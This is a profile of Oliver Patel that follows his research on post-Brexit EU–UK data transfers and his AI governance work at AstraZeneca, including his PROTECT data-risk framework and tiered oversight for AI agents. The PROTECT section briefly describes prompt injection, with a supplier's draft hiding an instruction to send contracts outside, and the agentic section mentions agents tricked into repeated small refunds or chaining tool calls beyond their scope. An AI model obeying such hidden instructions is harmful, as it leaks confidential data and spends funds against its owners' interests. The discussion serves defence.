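# Oliver Patel: from EU–UK data policy research to AI governance at AstraZeneca

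## Research and government work on EU–UK data transfers

Oliver Patel heads enterprise AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca and writes the newsletter Enterprise AI Governance. AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and technical controls an organisation uses to direct how its people build, buy and use AI. For companies that operate in Europe, part of this work concerns the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Patel came to AI from data protection, where for several years his main subject was whether personal data could legally keep moving from the EU to the UK after Brexit.

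Patel holds a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics. Industry Forum's *Oliver Patel*, a biography from his time at University College London (UCL), lists early jobs in the parliamentary office of the MP Chuka Umunna, the policy and research team of the innovation foundation Nesta, and UCL's Constitution Unit. He studied the Brexit negotiations from 2016 and data transfers from 2018, and was still at UCL in December 2020. He later became Head of Inbound Data Flows for the UK government, then Director of Public Policy at Holistic AI, an AI risk management company, before joining AstraZeneca. IAPP's *Oliver Patel*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership and training body, lists these last three jobs without dates.

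### Why Brexit put data flows at risk

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets data move freely between member states and restricts transfers outside the bloc. Until the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, a firm in Dublin could send customer records to a supplier in London as easily as to one in Cork. The UK then became a "third country" under the GDPR, even though it had copied the regulation into its own law.

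An adequacy decision is a ruling by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a non-EU country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The country's rules need not be identical to the EU's, but the Commission must consider the protection essentially equivalent. Although the GDPR was already part of UK law, it was uncertain whether the UK would receive a decision. Fox (2020), writing for the news site EURACTIV, traced the main doubt to the UK's surveillance regime and its place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had also suggested that the UK would move away from EU data law.

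Without an adequacy decision, a firm can still send personal data abroad, but it needs another legal mechanism. Most firms use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved for this purpose. Patel's *Written evidence (PBS0029)* (2020), which he submitted to a parliamentary inquiry into professional and business services, describes the procedure. A firm first maps its data flows, because the clauses have to describe the data and each point-to-point transfer needs its own set. The sender in the EU and the recipient in the UK then sign the clauses, and the data flows as before. Signing usually goes smoothly, though one side may use it to reopen other terms of the deal, such as liability.

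The expense comes from mapping data flows and doing the paperwork. UCL alone expected to amend up to 5,000 contracts. One lawyer told Patel that a client had wasted hundreds of thousands of pounds on a mapping exercise so large that the map was out of date by the time it was finished. Large multinationals can instead use binding corporate rules, under which a corporate group adopts data standards that an EU regulator has approved. Setting these up can take years, so they were little help to a company that began preparing in 2020.

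### Research at UCL

Patel worked at the UCL European Institute, the university's centre for research and public events on Europe. His profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists him as a Research Associate interested in the political, legal and constitutional aspects of Brexit, particularly from the EU's perspective. He was also the Institute's Manager. According to his Industry Forum biography, that job covered public policy engagement, partnerships, research strategy, operations and finance. The biography already lists AI policy and governance among the topics he published on, along with data protection and the liability of online intermediaries.

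In his Brexit commentary, he mostly explained events and made forecasts for a general audience. His author page on the UCL European Institute's blog includes "Brexit: is it possible to stop it?" from December 2018 and "Boris Johnson's Brexit policy explained" from a year later. In September 2018 he wrote that a deal was still likely despite the obstacles, and in October that the EU's negotiating strategy had worked so far but was risky.

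From about 2018, Patel directed a research project on EU–UK data transfers. He published two policy reports with Nathan Lea, a senior research associate at UCL's Institute of Health Informatics. The first, in August 2019, covered a no-deal Brexit, and the second, in May 2020, covered data flows between the EU and the United States and what their history implied for Britain. IAPP's *UCL policy paper analyzes EU-US data flows* highlighted the two researchers' view that the pending "Schrems II" case at the EU's Court of Justice would be "key".

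Britain's closest precedent was the EU's experience with the United States. In 2000 the EU and the US agreed the Safe Harbour framework, which let companies move personal data across the Atlantic. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2015, after the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought a complaint based on Edward Snowden's revelations about American mass surveillance. A replacement, Privacy Shield, followed within months, and more than 5,300 firms came to use it. In July 2020, two months after the Patel and Lea report, the Court struck that down too. It upheld standard contractual clauses but set stricter conditions on their use.

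Patel drew on this history in the evidence he wrote for Parliament in June 2020, before the Schrems II judgment. He argued that the Commission tends to be pragmatic about important trading partners, noting that it had given the US a partial adequacy decision although the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law. He therefore thought it "highly plausible" that the UK would get a decision too. But he expected campaign groups to challenge it in court immediately, and he warned that the Schrems II judgment might make a decision almost impossible. If a decision was delayed but still expected, he thought EU regulators might allow an unofficial grace period, as they had in 2015.

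He drew on more than eighty interviews he had conducted, from which he identified five effects of having no adequacy decision: higher compliance costs, a greater risk of GDPR fines, less digital trade with the EU, less investment, and the relocation of staff and infrastructure out of the UK. Digital trade would fall because, for example, an EU company that buys software from a small British supplier would face new paperwork and some legal risk, so it might switch to an EU competitor or ask for a lower price. The risk of fines would rise even with an adequacy decision, because British firms were losing access to the EU's "one-stop shop", under which a company answers to a single lead regulator. After Brexit, the British regulator and one or more EU regulators could each fine a firm for the same wrongdoing.

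Patel did not claim to know how large these effects would be. He told the committee that his research could not separate them from the rest of Brexit or from the pandemic, and that there was virtually no precedent to measure. When Safe Harbour was struck down, companies spent heavily on compliance, but data kept moving, regulators took no enforcement action and the wider economy suffered no major harm. He thought disruption would hurt cloud computing, software and data centres in particular, but was "not going to cripple the economy". Some of his sources are anonymous interviewees, so readers cannot check them. His restraint still counts in the document's favour, because nearly every business group he dealt with wanted an adequacy decision and had reason to exaggerate the damage.

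### The £1.6 billion estimate

Five months later, Patel co-wrote the New Economics Foundation's *The cost of data inadequacy* (2020) with Duncan McCann, a senior researcher at the think tank, and Javier Ruiz, an independent digital policy consultant. They estimated that UK firms would pay between £1 billion and £1.6 billion if the EU withheld adequacy. They had interviewed over sixty lawyers, data protection officers, business representatives and academics in the UK and the EU.

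The estimate starts from a cost per firm. The notes to the press release, the New Economics Foundation's *UK companies could face new costs up to £1.6bn* (2020), split this cost into legal fees, which the authors estimated from interviews with experts, and data mapping. For the mapping they borrowed from the Commission's costing of data protection impact assessments, the risk reviews that the GDPR requires for some uses of data. Decision Marketing's *Firms face £1.6bn hit within weeks with no EU data deal* gives the range for such assessments as £12,450 for a small one to £133,000 for a large one. The authors used only a part of that cost. Subtracting the legal fees from the published totals shows roughly how much:

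| Size of firm | Legal fees | Data mapping (by subtraction) | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | £2,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| Small | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Medium | £10,000 | £9,555 | £19,555 |
| Large | £100,000 | £62,790 | £162,790 |

The authors then had to estimate how many firms were affected, because no dataset counts British companies that receive personal data from the EU. One proxy was the share of firms that took website orders from the EU, from government figures for 2016. Another was the EU's share of a sector's exports between 2016 and 2018, excluding the quarter of sectors that use the least data. They added finance and insurance by hand, using the EU's share of exports and the proportion of service exports that are digitally enabled.

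The last step was to decide who pays. Interviewees expected most of the cost to land on the British side of each contract but could not say how much, so the authors assumed between 50% and 75%. The whole calculation is then:

UK cost = *s* × (£3,000 × micro firms + £10,000 × small firms + £19,555 × medium firms + £162,790 × large firms)

where *s* is the British share. The Foundation's summary and method notes leave out the number of firms in each group, so nobody can redo the multiplication from them. It is possible to work backwards some of the way. If £1 billion is 50% of the total bill, the bill is £2 billion; if £1.6 billion is 75% of it, the bill is about £2.13 billion. Allowing for rounding, these are the same number. The gap between £1 billion and £1.6 billion therefore seems to come entirely from the uncertainty about who pays, and the range includes no allowance for error in the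 cost per firm or in the number of firms. A bill of about £2.1 billion would correspond to 700,000 micro firms if only micro firms were affected, or to some 13,000 large ones if only large firms were. The true mix must lie somewhere between, and it matters a good deal, since one large firm adds as much to the total as 54 micro firms.

The proxies for the number of firms are rough. The EU's share of a sector's exports measures money, so it can overstate the number when a few big exporters account for most of the sales and their smaller competitors sell nothing abroad. The website figures probably understate it, because a company can receive EU personal data without selling online.

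The weakest assumption is that every affected firm would obey the law. Patel himself had told Parliament in June that regulators had rarely acted against unlawful transfers, so many start-ups and small firms might carry on without the clauses. He cited a 2019 finding by the Federation of Small Businesses that many such firms did not know the clauses existed, and the head of a regional chamber of commerce told him that no member had raised post-Brexit data transfers since 2016. The total cost is proportional to compliance, so if half the firms in every size group had ignored the rules, it would have been £500 million to £800 million, plus an unknown risk of fines.

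The New Economics Foundation called its modelling "relatively conservative", which is fair in one respect, because the total covers only compliance costs. The authors left out lost trade and investment, which they said needed more research. Decision Marketing nevertheless told its readers to expect potentially tens of billions more in lost revenues. In its own summary, the Foundation called the loss of adequacy "far from economic armageddon". It asked the government to publish data and modelling tools for this kind of research, give firms simple guidance on the clauses, and set money aside for small businesses that could not afford to comply.

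The EU granted adequacy in June 2021, so the forecast was never tested. In its 2024 impact assessment for the *Data (Use and Access) Act*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that contract clauses would cost a one-off £190 million to £460 million if the UK lost adequacy, well under a third of the 2020 figure. It also estimated £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. The comparison with the 2020 figure is only partial, because the department used a different model and assumed a later loss. It also had some interest in a low number, since it was making the case for a law that critics might see as a threat to adequacy. Even so, its figures imply £1.05 billion to £2.1 billion in lost export revenue over five years without adequacy, several times the cost of the contract clauses. If these estimates are right, the 2020 report probably overstated the cost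 of contract clauses and left out the larger cost of lost exports.

### Head of Inbound Data Flows

Patel then went to work for the UK government on the problem he had been studying. He worked on "inbound" transfers, meaning data coming into the UK, which Brexit had put in doubt. The government had already committed to letting data flow out to the EU. According to the IAPP biography, he "led efforts to deliver the EU-UK data adequacy agreements".

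The biography does not give the date when Patel joined the government. The *Note on the future UK-EU relationship on data* (2021), from Parliament's EU Services Sub-Committee, lists a private briefing that he gave on 17 December 2020 as Head of Public Policy and Partnerships at the UCL European Institute, so he joined after that date unless he held both jobs at once. Talks between the UK and the Commission had begun in March 2020, as Fox reported, and the Commission was already assessing British law by November. It adopted its decisions on 28 June 2021. If Patel helped to obtain them, he did so in the last six months of the process.

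"Agreements" is also a loose word for the outcome, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology itself describes adequacy as a unilateral EU process that the Commission manages. The Commission consults the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, and needs the approval of the member states, but the country under assessment has no vote. A British official could explain UK law, answer the Commission's questions, and make the case in Brussels and the national capitals. Patel may well have led that work on the British side, and two years of research on the EU's likely objections would have been good preparation. But the claim rests on a speaker biography, and no public document shows which parts of the work were his. If he started only after June 2021, his job would have been to protect decisions that the Commission had already made.

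What the law firm Wiggin (2021) describes as a "bridging mechanism" in the EU–UK trade agreement kept data flowing to British firms until 30 June 2021. Patel had predicted a similar grace period, but he expected it to come from regulators holding off enforcement rather than from a treaty. Two days before the mechanism expired, the EU adopted two adequacy decisions for the UK. As the European Commission announced in *Data protection* (2021), one falls under the GDPR and the other under the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers data that police and criminal justice bodies handle. Both had a sunset clause, under which they would lapse after four years unless the Commission renewed them. By November 2021 the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, was warning in *The three deaths of EU-UK data adequacy* (2021) about a government consultation on changes to British data law. Ministers maintained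 that the changes gave the EU no grounds to withdraw adequacy.

Parliament eventually passed a reform, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in 2025. The Commission extended the old decisions by six months, to 27 December 2025, so that it could examine the amended law. It renewed both on 19 December, after an opinion from the Data Protection Board and a vote in favour by the member states (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The GDPR decision now also covers data for UK immigration control, which the 2021 version had left out (eucrim, *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*). No court had annulled the original decisions, although Patel had thought legal challenges very likely. The renewed decisions run until 27 December 2031, and the Commission will review them after four years.

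## The move to Holistic AI and AstraZeneca

Patel's interest in AI predates his work on data transfers. In AI Unscripted's *AI Governance in Pharma with Oliver Patel*, a podcast interview with a rough automatic transcript, he traces it to his master's degree, when he took courses in bioethics and the philosophy of mind and studied whether a machine could be conscious. There were no jobs in AI ethics then, so he went into data privacy research, which also combined technology and public policy. From about 2019, he saw AI governance rise on the political agenda.

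In the interview, Patel doesn't mention Holistic AI, where he was Director of Public Policy between his government job and AstraZeneca. No known source dates that role, but he probably held it in 2022, for months rather than years. He was still at UCL in December 2020, spent a couple of years in government by his own account, and joined AstraZeneca at the start of 2023. That last date is consistent with the notes to a February 2026 podcast, Law://WhatsNext's *AI Governance*, which mention his "over three years" at the company.

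Holistic AI sells software and audits to organisations that use AI. In *Holistic AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the company describes a product for Local Law 144, New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. The software compares a tool's results across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. For example, if a tool passed 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women's pass rate would be three-quarters of men's. Holistic AI also offers a general AI governance platform, preparation for the EU AI Act, and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a client's model misbehave. A director of public policy would ordinarily follow laws like New York's, but no publication of Patel's from the company has been found, so what he did there is mostly a guess.

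### AstraZeneca's AI governance before 2023

AstraZeneca had been working on AI governance for more than two years when Patel arrived. In November 2020 its board published ethics principles that commit the company to respect privacy, build secure systems, treat people fairly, be open about the limits of its AI and be able to explain the AI's decisions. Humans must also oversee each system and answer for its benefits. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, later followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, drew practical lessons from the same period.

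The company let each business area build its own governance, provided it fitted the principles. It wrote a compliance document and a Responsible AI Playbook for the whole company. The compliance document turned the principles into more concrete requirements, and the playbook was an online guide to developing, testing and deploying AI. The company also set up an advisory service for project teams and an "AI resolution board" to review high-risk uses. About four full-time staff coordinated all this. Drafting the principles took over six months, and spreading them through the business took another year. Even then, parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document.

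In the last quarter of 2021 AstraZeneca brought in an outside firm to check whether its practices matched its principles. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance, then looked closely at selected projects that built or used AI. They questioned managers and developers and read sample documents but did not inspect code or data or test any model's output, which surprised some of the staff. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of employees' time, roughly equivalent to three or four people working on it full-time. Mökander and Floridi sat in on the meetings and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each.

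Much of the difficulty was in deciding what counted as AI. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using long-established statistical methods. The internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition would leave some risks unchecked, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods that already worked. The Playbook dealt with this by giving examples. A t-test (a standard check of whether two groups differ) run during data analysis is out of scope, but an automated test that helps decide which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins is in scope.

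This was practical, but a set of examples did not give the auditors a full list of the company's AI systems, which they still lacked in 2021. They relied on the business areas to choose projects for closer review, so an area could put forward its best-run projects. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the systems the company bought in. One employee had tried to get a partner's training data and failed. Mökander and Floridi warned that if a company applies looser rules to outside systems, managers may outsource their riskier projects.

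The studies are good evidence of how the company ran its governance but weak evidence of whether its AI became any safer. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure effects on the behaviour of AI systems, and they concluded that an audit without technical tests cannot verify such effects. There is also a conflict of interest, because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and three of the second study's five authors were employees who had helped run the programme. The researchers did publish unflattering details about the company, which makes their account easier to trust.

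### Patel's remit and who else shares the work

Patel was Enterprise AI Governance Lead before becoming Head of Enterprise AI Governance by 13 November 2025. GRC World Forums' *Oliver Patel, Head of Enterprise AI Governance, AstraZeneca* lists him under the later title for a keynote scheduled for that day. No source gives the exact date of the change, and the role itself may have stayed the same. IAPP uses both titles in a single biography, and Patel told AI Unscripted that he joined to head the function.

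According to his biography on the OECD's AI policy site, the function creates and implements the policies, standards and processes for AI that the company develops, buys or uses, and keeps them in line with regulation worldwide. In AI Unscripted, he divides the framework into five parts: policies and standards, risk assessment of new projects, a record of AI activity across the company, tracking of new regulation, and training. He considers training the most important because he sees AI governance as mainly about changing how people work.

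Several other people at AstraZeneca describe parts of this job as theirs. Ian Dix led an Enterprise Data Office of more than 200 people in 2024. In DataIQ's *Ian Dix, Head of the Enterprise Data Office, AstraZeneca* (2024), he said his office helped define company-wide standards for data and AI, designed the controls that enforce them, and was setting up a risk management framework for both. Separate data offices in research, finance and other functions were responsible for standards in their own areas.

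In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), chief data officer Brian Dummann said his team was combining the privacy, security and AI governance checks that separate groups had handled. He also described an "AI Accelerator", which brings technology, legal, compliance and governance staff together to speed up approvals.

Research and development has its own AI governance team. According to an August 2025 job advert for AstraZeneca's *Senior Director, AI Governance*, the post-holder leads AI governance strategy for research, including its assessments and policies, and liaises with "enterprise governance", presumably Patel's function. The team belongs to the R&D Data Office, where the 2022 study's three AstraZeneca co-authors worked. The office that helped build the early system therefore still ran part of it well into Patel's tenure.

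No public source shows whom Patel reports to, or where his authority ends and Dix's or Dummann's begins. The evidence supports the narrower claim that he leads the company-wide function and oversees the development of its framework. The principles, the Playbook and the resolution board predate his job, and Dummann presents the combined assessment as his own team's work.

### How an AI proposal moves through the company

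Suppose a research team wants a system that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial. AstraZeneca's full procedure is not public, but its staff have confirmed parts of it at different times, and some of those parts may have changed since.

The team first has to check whether the rules apply, and they do, because the Playbook uses this as its example of a system in scope. The project should then go into an inventory. Patel told AI Unscripted that the company keeps track of its AI activities, and on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI in November 2025, he named an inventory as a core part of AI governance in general. AstraZeneca has not publicly confirmed that it now has a complete inventory or said what an entry contains.

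Risk classification comes next, a step AstraZeneca's staff have confirmed. Mökander and Floridi reported that the company rated systems as low, medium or high risk by the kinds of risk they posed to people and the company, and by how far they made decisions without human judgement. The trial system would probably rate high on the first criterion, while a doctor's approval of each assignment might lower its rating on the second. The studies do not cover how the company weighed the two criteria, and it is unclear whether it has since matched its classes to those of the EU AI Act.

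The team then fills in an assessment. In October 2025, Dummann wanted one form to cover several areas, such as privacy and security, and show where a project needs further review. He wanted processes that once took weeks or months to take hours or days. Because this is a research project, the R&D governance team would presumably assess it too. Under the 2021 arrangements, a high-risk system went to the resolution board. By 2025, Dummann was describing expert teams that concentrate on high-risk work while employees make more of the first decisions themselves. It is not public whether the board still exists or who can refuse a project outright.

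Monitoring after launch is the least documented step. The best source is Domino's *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, a software vendor's account of Dummann's views. It covers agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. AstraZeneca had built its earlier rules for systems that take one input and return one output, and those rules stopped working once agents began calling other agents and opening systems on a person's behalf. Dummann's answer is to log every action an agent takes and the permissions it uses, and to route requests through a central gateway to more than 75 approved models. No public source shows how often anyone rechecks the accuracy of an ordinary predictive model like the trial system, or who can switch it off.

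The company has good reason to leave more decisions to its staff. AstraZeneca had about 1,000 active AI pilots in April 2026, its finance chief told Fortune (2026). If employees spent as many hours reviewing those pilots as they spent on the 2021 audit, each pilot would get two hours. Patel argued in Law://WhatsNext that a committee cannot review every use when anyone in the organisation can set up an AI tool in seconds. The risk is that an employee wrongly rates a project as harmless and the experts never see it.

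A lot therefore depends on training. AstraZeneca runs a voluntary programme called "Thriving in the Age of AI", which covers regulation, the limits of the technology and its tendency to produce false information. Dummann said in CDO Magazine's *What's Next for Healthcare AI?* (2025) that more than 17,000 employees had earned some level of certification by November 2025. That was less than a fifth of the company's workforce of over 90,000, though he expected the share to pass a third by the end of the year. Patel's part in the programme is uncertain, because Pharma IQ, a conference organiser, billed him to present it but credited "the team at AstraZeneca" with the work.

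### The claim of world-leading maturity

In an advert for Patel's keynote, GRC World Forums credits him with leading the development of "one of the world’s most mature enterprise AI governance frameworks", but the advert gives no evidence for this.

Evidence that the framework is mature would start with an outside assessment against a published standard, such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It would also help to know what share of the company's AI systems are in the inventory, how many were assessed before launch, how many projects reviewers changed or stopped, and how often systems still caused harm. Ranking the framework among the most mature would also require the same figures from other large companies. None of this appears to be public. The business school IMD has written about AstraZeneca's principles and training, but it described the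 programme without testing it.

The claim has some basis. AstraZeneca published its principles in 2020 and paid for an outside audit a year later, well before the EU AI Act became law, and it has kept a dedicated function since. But starting early doesn't guarantee a mature system, and the company's own technologists sound less sure than the event organiser. Domino mentions a more recent internal AI audit whose "eye-opening results" led to structural changes, but gives no findings. In CIJ Europe's *AstraZeneca’s Chief Architect on Scaling Enterprise AI*, the architect, Filin-Matthews, predicted that in five years "we'll have learned a lot, failed in some areas", and that the governance and control of agents would still fall short.

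## The newsletter, training and talks

Patel publishes most of his advice in Enterprise AI Governance, a free Substack newsletter. Reletter's directory page, *Enterprise AI Governance*, counted 46 issues by mid-2026 and dated the newsletter's founding to about two years earlier, so it probably began in 2024. That is closer to one issue a fortnight, though the directory calls it weekly. The newsletter had nearly 8,000 subscribers in April 2026, according to Patel's biography for his conference keynote, *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance* (Patel, 2026). A later biography, for an event run by the research firm ISG, gives more than 8,000. Both numbers presumably come from Patel.

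In a typical issue, Patel sorts a broad subject into a short list with an acronym or a number and fits it onto a one-page graphic that he calls a cheat sheet. In 2026 he covered templates for AI risk assessments, reading on agentic AI, and the changes to the EU AI Act. He labels the keynote as personal views, so his advice is weak evidence of what AstraZeneca does.

### The PROTECT framework

*The PROTECT Framework* (Patel, 2025) sorts the ways a company can lose control of its data through AI into seven groups, one for each letter of PROTECT. For example, an employee at a manufacturer might paste a confidential supply contract into a free public chatbot and ask for a summary.

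P stands for public AI tool usage. Patel calls this arguably the most severe of the data risks, because it is easy to do and hard to prevent. Once the employee presses enter, the manufacturer no longer controls what happens to the text. The chatbot's provider may train a future model on it, and that model may reproduce the terms for a competitor. A court may order the provider to keep the chat, as happened to OpenAI in New York. If the employee shares the chat by link, it may turn up on the public internet. Patel gives no figures for how often any of this harms a company. A leak through training would also require the provider to use that chat, the model to memorise the contract, and someone to extract it. The court order and the exposed chat logs are stronger examples because both have happened.

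He calls his remedy the 3 Gs. Guidance means teaching employees why pasting the data is dangerous. Greenlight means giving them approved tools good enough that they don't look for others. Guardrails are technical and legal controls on the approved tools, such as software that scans uploads and blocks certain kinds of data. These controls would not have stopped the employee in the example, who used an unapproved tool. The manufacturer would have had to rely on training and the quality of its own chatbot.

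The same paste may also fall under C, for compliance, copyright and contractual breaches. Supply contracts often have a confidentiality clause, and sharing the text with a chatbot provider could breach it. The signatories' names are personal data, so the GDPR requires a lawful basis for using them, such as consent or legitimate interests. Patel wants legal review before a team obtains data, trains a model or launches a system. Those reviews suit formal projects but do little to stop an individual employee from pasting text into a chatbot, so he also asks for company-wide training.

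If the chatbot runs on American servers, the paste may raise a problem under the last T, transfer violations, which Patel used to research. He advises companies to check first whether an American vendor belongs to the current EU–US data framework, since they need standard contractual clauses only if it doesn't. He also mentions a US rule from January 2025 that restricts transfers of sensitive personal data from the US to countries such as China and Russia.

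O stands for opportunistic vendors. If the manufacturer pays for a chatbot instead, the vendor's terms may let it train on the manufacturer's prompts and then sell the improved model to the manufacturer's rivals. Patel suggests a contract that forbids this use of prompts, logs and outputs. He thinks the risk is lower, and may disappear, if the vendor uses the data only for models that no other customer can access.

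The legal department might also lose patience and build its own contract summariser without telling anyone, which would be a rogue internal AI project (the R). Nobody would have checked its privacy or security, and fixing it after launch could be expensive. Patel blames enthusiasm, competing priorities and ignorance of the rules more than malice, so his main answer is to make the approval process easier.

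Even an approved assistant can expose the contract. E covers embedded assistants and agents, or AI inside everyday software such as email and document libraries. If someone saved the contract in a folder that the whole company can open, a colleague who asks the assistant about supplier prices may get the confidential terms in reply. The folder permissions were already wrong, but without the assistant, someone would have had to stumble on the file. The first T covers technical attacks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. A supplier's draft could contain a hidden instruction to send other contracts to an outside address. Patel recommends input checks, output filters and adversarial testing. He also warns that no technical control can fully prevent such attacks, so companies should limit what data an assistant can reach and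 what it can do.

PROTECT is a good checklist but less useful for deciding what to fix first, because Patel singles out public tools as the worst risk without ranking the other six. The groups also overlap. The manufacturer's single paste may belong to three of them, so a company that counted incidents by letter would count some more than once.

### Proportionate governance and the case against bans

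The manufacturer could instead ban AI. Reletter lists a mid-2026 article by Patel, "Banning AI is not an effective AI policy", about organisations that still respond to AI with severe restrictions or bans. PROTECT already contains much of the case against bans. Thousands of AI tools are easily accessible, most of them free or cheap, and employees are under pressure to use them. Patel regards unofficial use as "ubiquitous". If he is right, a ban mostly removes the approved chatbot and leaves the public one available, which is the outcome he fears most.

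He gave other reasons on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, where he argued that a governance team's role is to help an organisation adopt AI safely and quickly, and that it has to choose which issues to press. In PROTECT he warns that the number of AI projects can overwhelm the team and distract it from the serious risks. He therefore wants more scrutiny for projects that use more sensitive data, and more still when the data goes to an outside vendor. Under that rule, a project that summarises published press releases would get a quick look, and one that sends patient records to a supplier's model would get a full review.

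Patel is less opposed to prohibition than his headline suggests. He rejects blanket bans, but he tells companies that want control of their data to keep employees off public AI tools, and he wants contracts that stop vendors from training on that data. PROTECT contains no data on whether bans lead employees to use AI in secret, though they probably do. A ban might still be sensible for a small firm that handles very sensitive material and cannot afford to vet vendors.

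Lighter governance has some independent support. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), writing for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, argue for "minimum viable governance", which means governing each thing at the lowest level it requires. The centre's earlier research found that organisations with well-developed practices for applying this approach to policy halved the average time they took to make complex decisions. Their teams also identified new opportunities at three times the rate of their peers. These organisations may simply have been better run, though, and neither measure shows whether lighter rules let more harm through.

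A more serious objection is that companies are poor judges of what is proportionate for themselves. Two other guests on The Road to Accountable AI have made versions of it. Trey Causey sees a basic conflict between business objectives and the aims of responsible AI teams, whose successes are often invisible because the harm never happens. Ravit Dotan argues that companies often know what they should do but leave it to separate teams without power or resources, while their incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. In Dotan's view, frameworks prescribe what a company should have in place but leave out how to get the organisation to accept it. This criticism applies directly to Patel's PROTECT framework, which requires a review before launch but doesn't explain what to do when an executive wants to launch anyway.

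The best reply in Patel's writing comes from his emphasis on changing how people work. If employees avoid reviews because the process is slow and confusing, a simpler process will bring more projects in, even if the governance team has no more power than before. He also noted on the podcast that the EU AI Act incorporates AI literacy, risk classification and keeping an AI inventory, so a governance team can tell a reluctant executive that these are matters of compliance. That is a decent answer where the Act applies. Dotan's objection still mostly stands, because elsewhere a team whose job is to enable adoption must still refuse projects that its own employer wants, and nothing in PROTECT or the 3 Gs gives it a veto.

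### Advice on agentic AI

Agents make proportionate review harder, because a company has to judge each action as well as each project. Patel's basic advice in PROTECT is to start with low-risk tasks and data, record what agents do, and apply "least privilege", which limits an agent to the data its task needs.

In 2026, Patel gave a joint session at an IAPP conference, *Human Out of the Loop*, with Martin Woodward, responsible AI officer at the recruitment company Randstad, and Elena Maran, founder of the firm Alethesis AI. They divided a company's agents into four groups by source. Employees build some with simple tools, engineering and business teams develop others, and the company buys more from vendors. Software suppliers also add agents to platforms the company already uses, sometimes by the hundred. The 3 Gs address only the first group, so the other three need their own controls.

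The speakers rejected the idea that a person should approve every action, since this is slow and expensive, and staff under pressure will find ways around it. They also rejected leaving agents to run with nobody in a position to step in. They proposed sorting actions by risk and giving each one of five levels of oversight:

- the agent acts and the system logs it
- the agent acts and the system alerts an oversight team
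- a designated person approves the action first
- two people sign off, at a senior level
- the system blocks the action until a governance board has reviewed it

To choose a level, the company identifies the business area, then the process, then the type of decision, and finally the details of the case, such as the amount and whether anyone can reverse the decision. One of their example decisions is a refund above €10,000. In a customer service system, a €40 refund might go through with a log entry, while a €12,000 refund waits for a manager.

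The weakness is that harmless actions can add up. An agent tricked into paying 300 refunds of €40 has also spent €12,000, and no manager has seen any of them. The speakers list a related risk, that agents may chain tool calls beyond their intended scope, but a company will not catch this by sorting actions one at a time. It would also need limits on totals and on sequences of actions.

The speakers also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU AI Act. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider assesses whether it meets the law's requirements. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it may affect compliance. An agent can change after launch as its memory grows and it finds new tools, and without detailed logs nobody can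 tell when it has been substantially modified. However, the logging the speakers recommend would make at least some of the drift visible, and a provider could plan for certain changes in its first assessment, so compliance is difficult for such agents but not obviously impossible.

In his April 2026 keynote, Patel cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) as evidence of what companies do in practice. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners about the agents their organisations run, and found that worries about reliability push practitioners towards simple designs that are easy to control, with restricted environments, limited autonomy and people checking the output. These findings closely match Patel's advice and show that his approach is common and workable, but a survey of current practice can't show that these limits prevent harm, or that companies will keep them as agents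 improve.

### The guide to the EU AI Act amendments

Patel also uses the newsletter to follow changes in the law. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the European Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. The week after that vote, Patel's *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) compared the three positions and the existing law across eight areas, condensing more than 180 pages of legal text into a single graphic.

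The most important change for companies was a delay to the Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include AI in recruitment. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Patel reported that all three institutions were converging on 2 December 2027, which would give companies 16 more months. He also said that the Council and Parliament had trimmed some of the Commission's bolder simplifications, for example on sensitive personal data, and that both broadly backed adding a prohibited practice. He saw the early amendments as a sign of how hard it is to regulate AI as soon as the EU did, and of the pressure to reduce the burden on business.

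None of this was law yet. One reader commented under the post that companies had to choose between preparing for August and betting on an extension. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May that kept the December 2027 date, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026). The EU published the amendments as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. Companies that bet on an extension would have got it nine days before the original deadline of 2 August.

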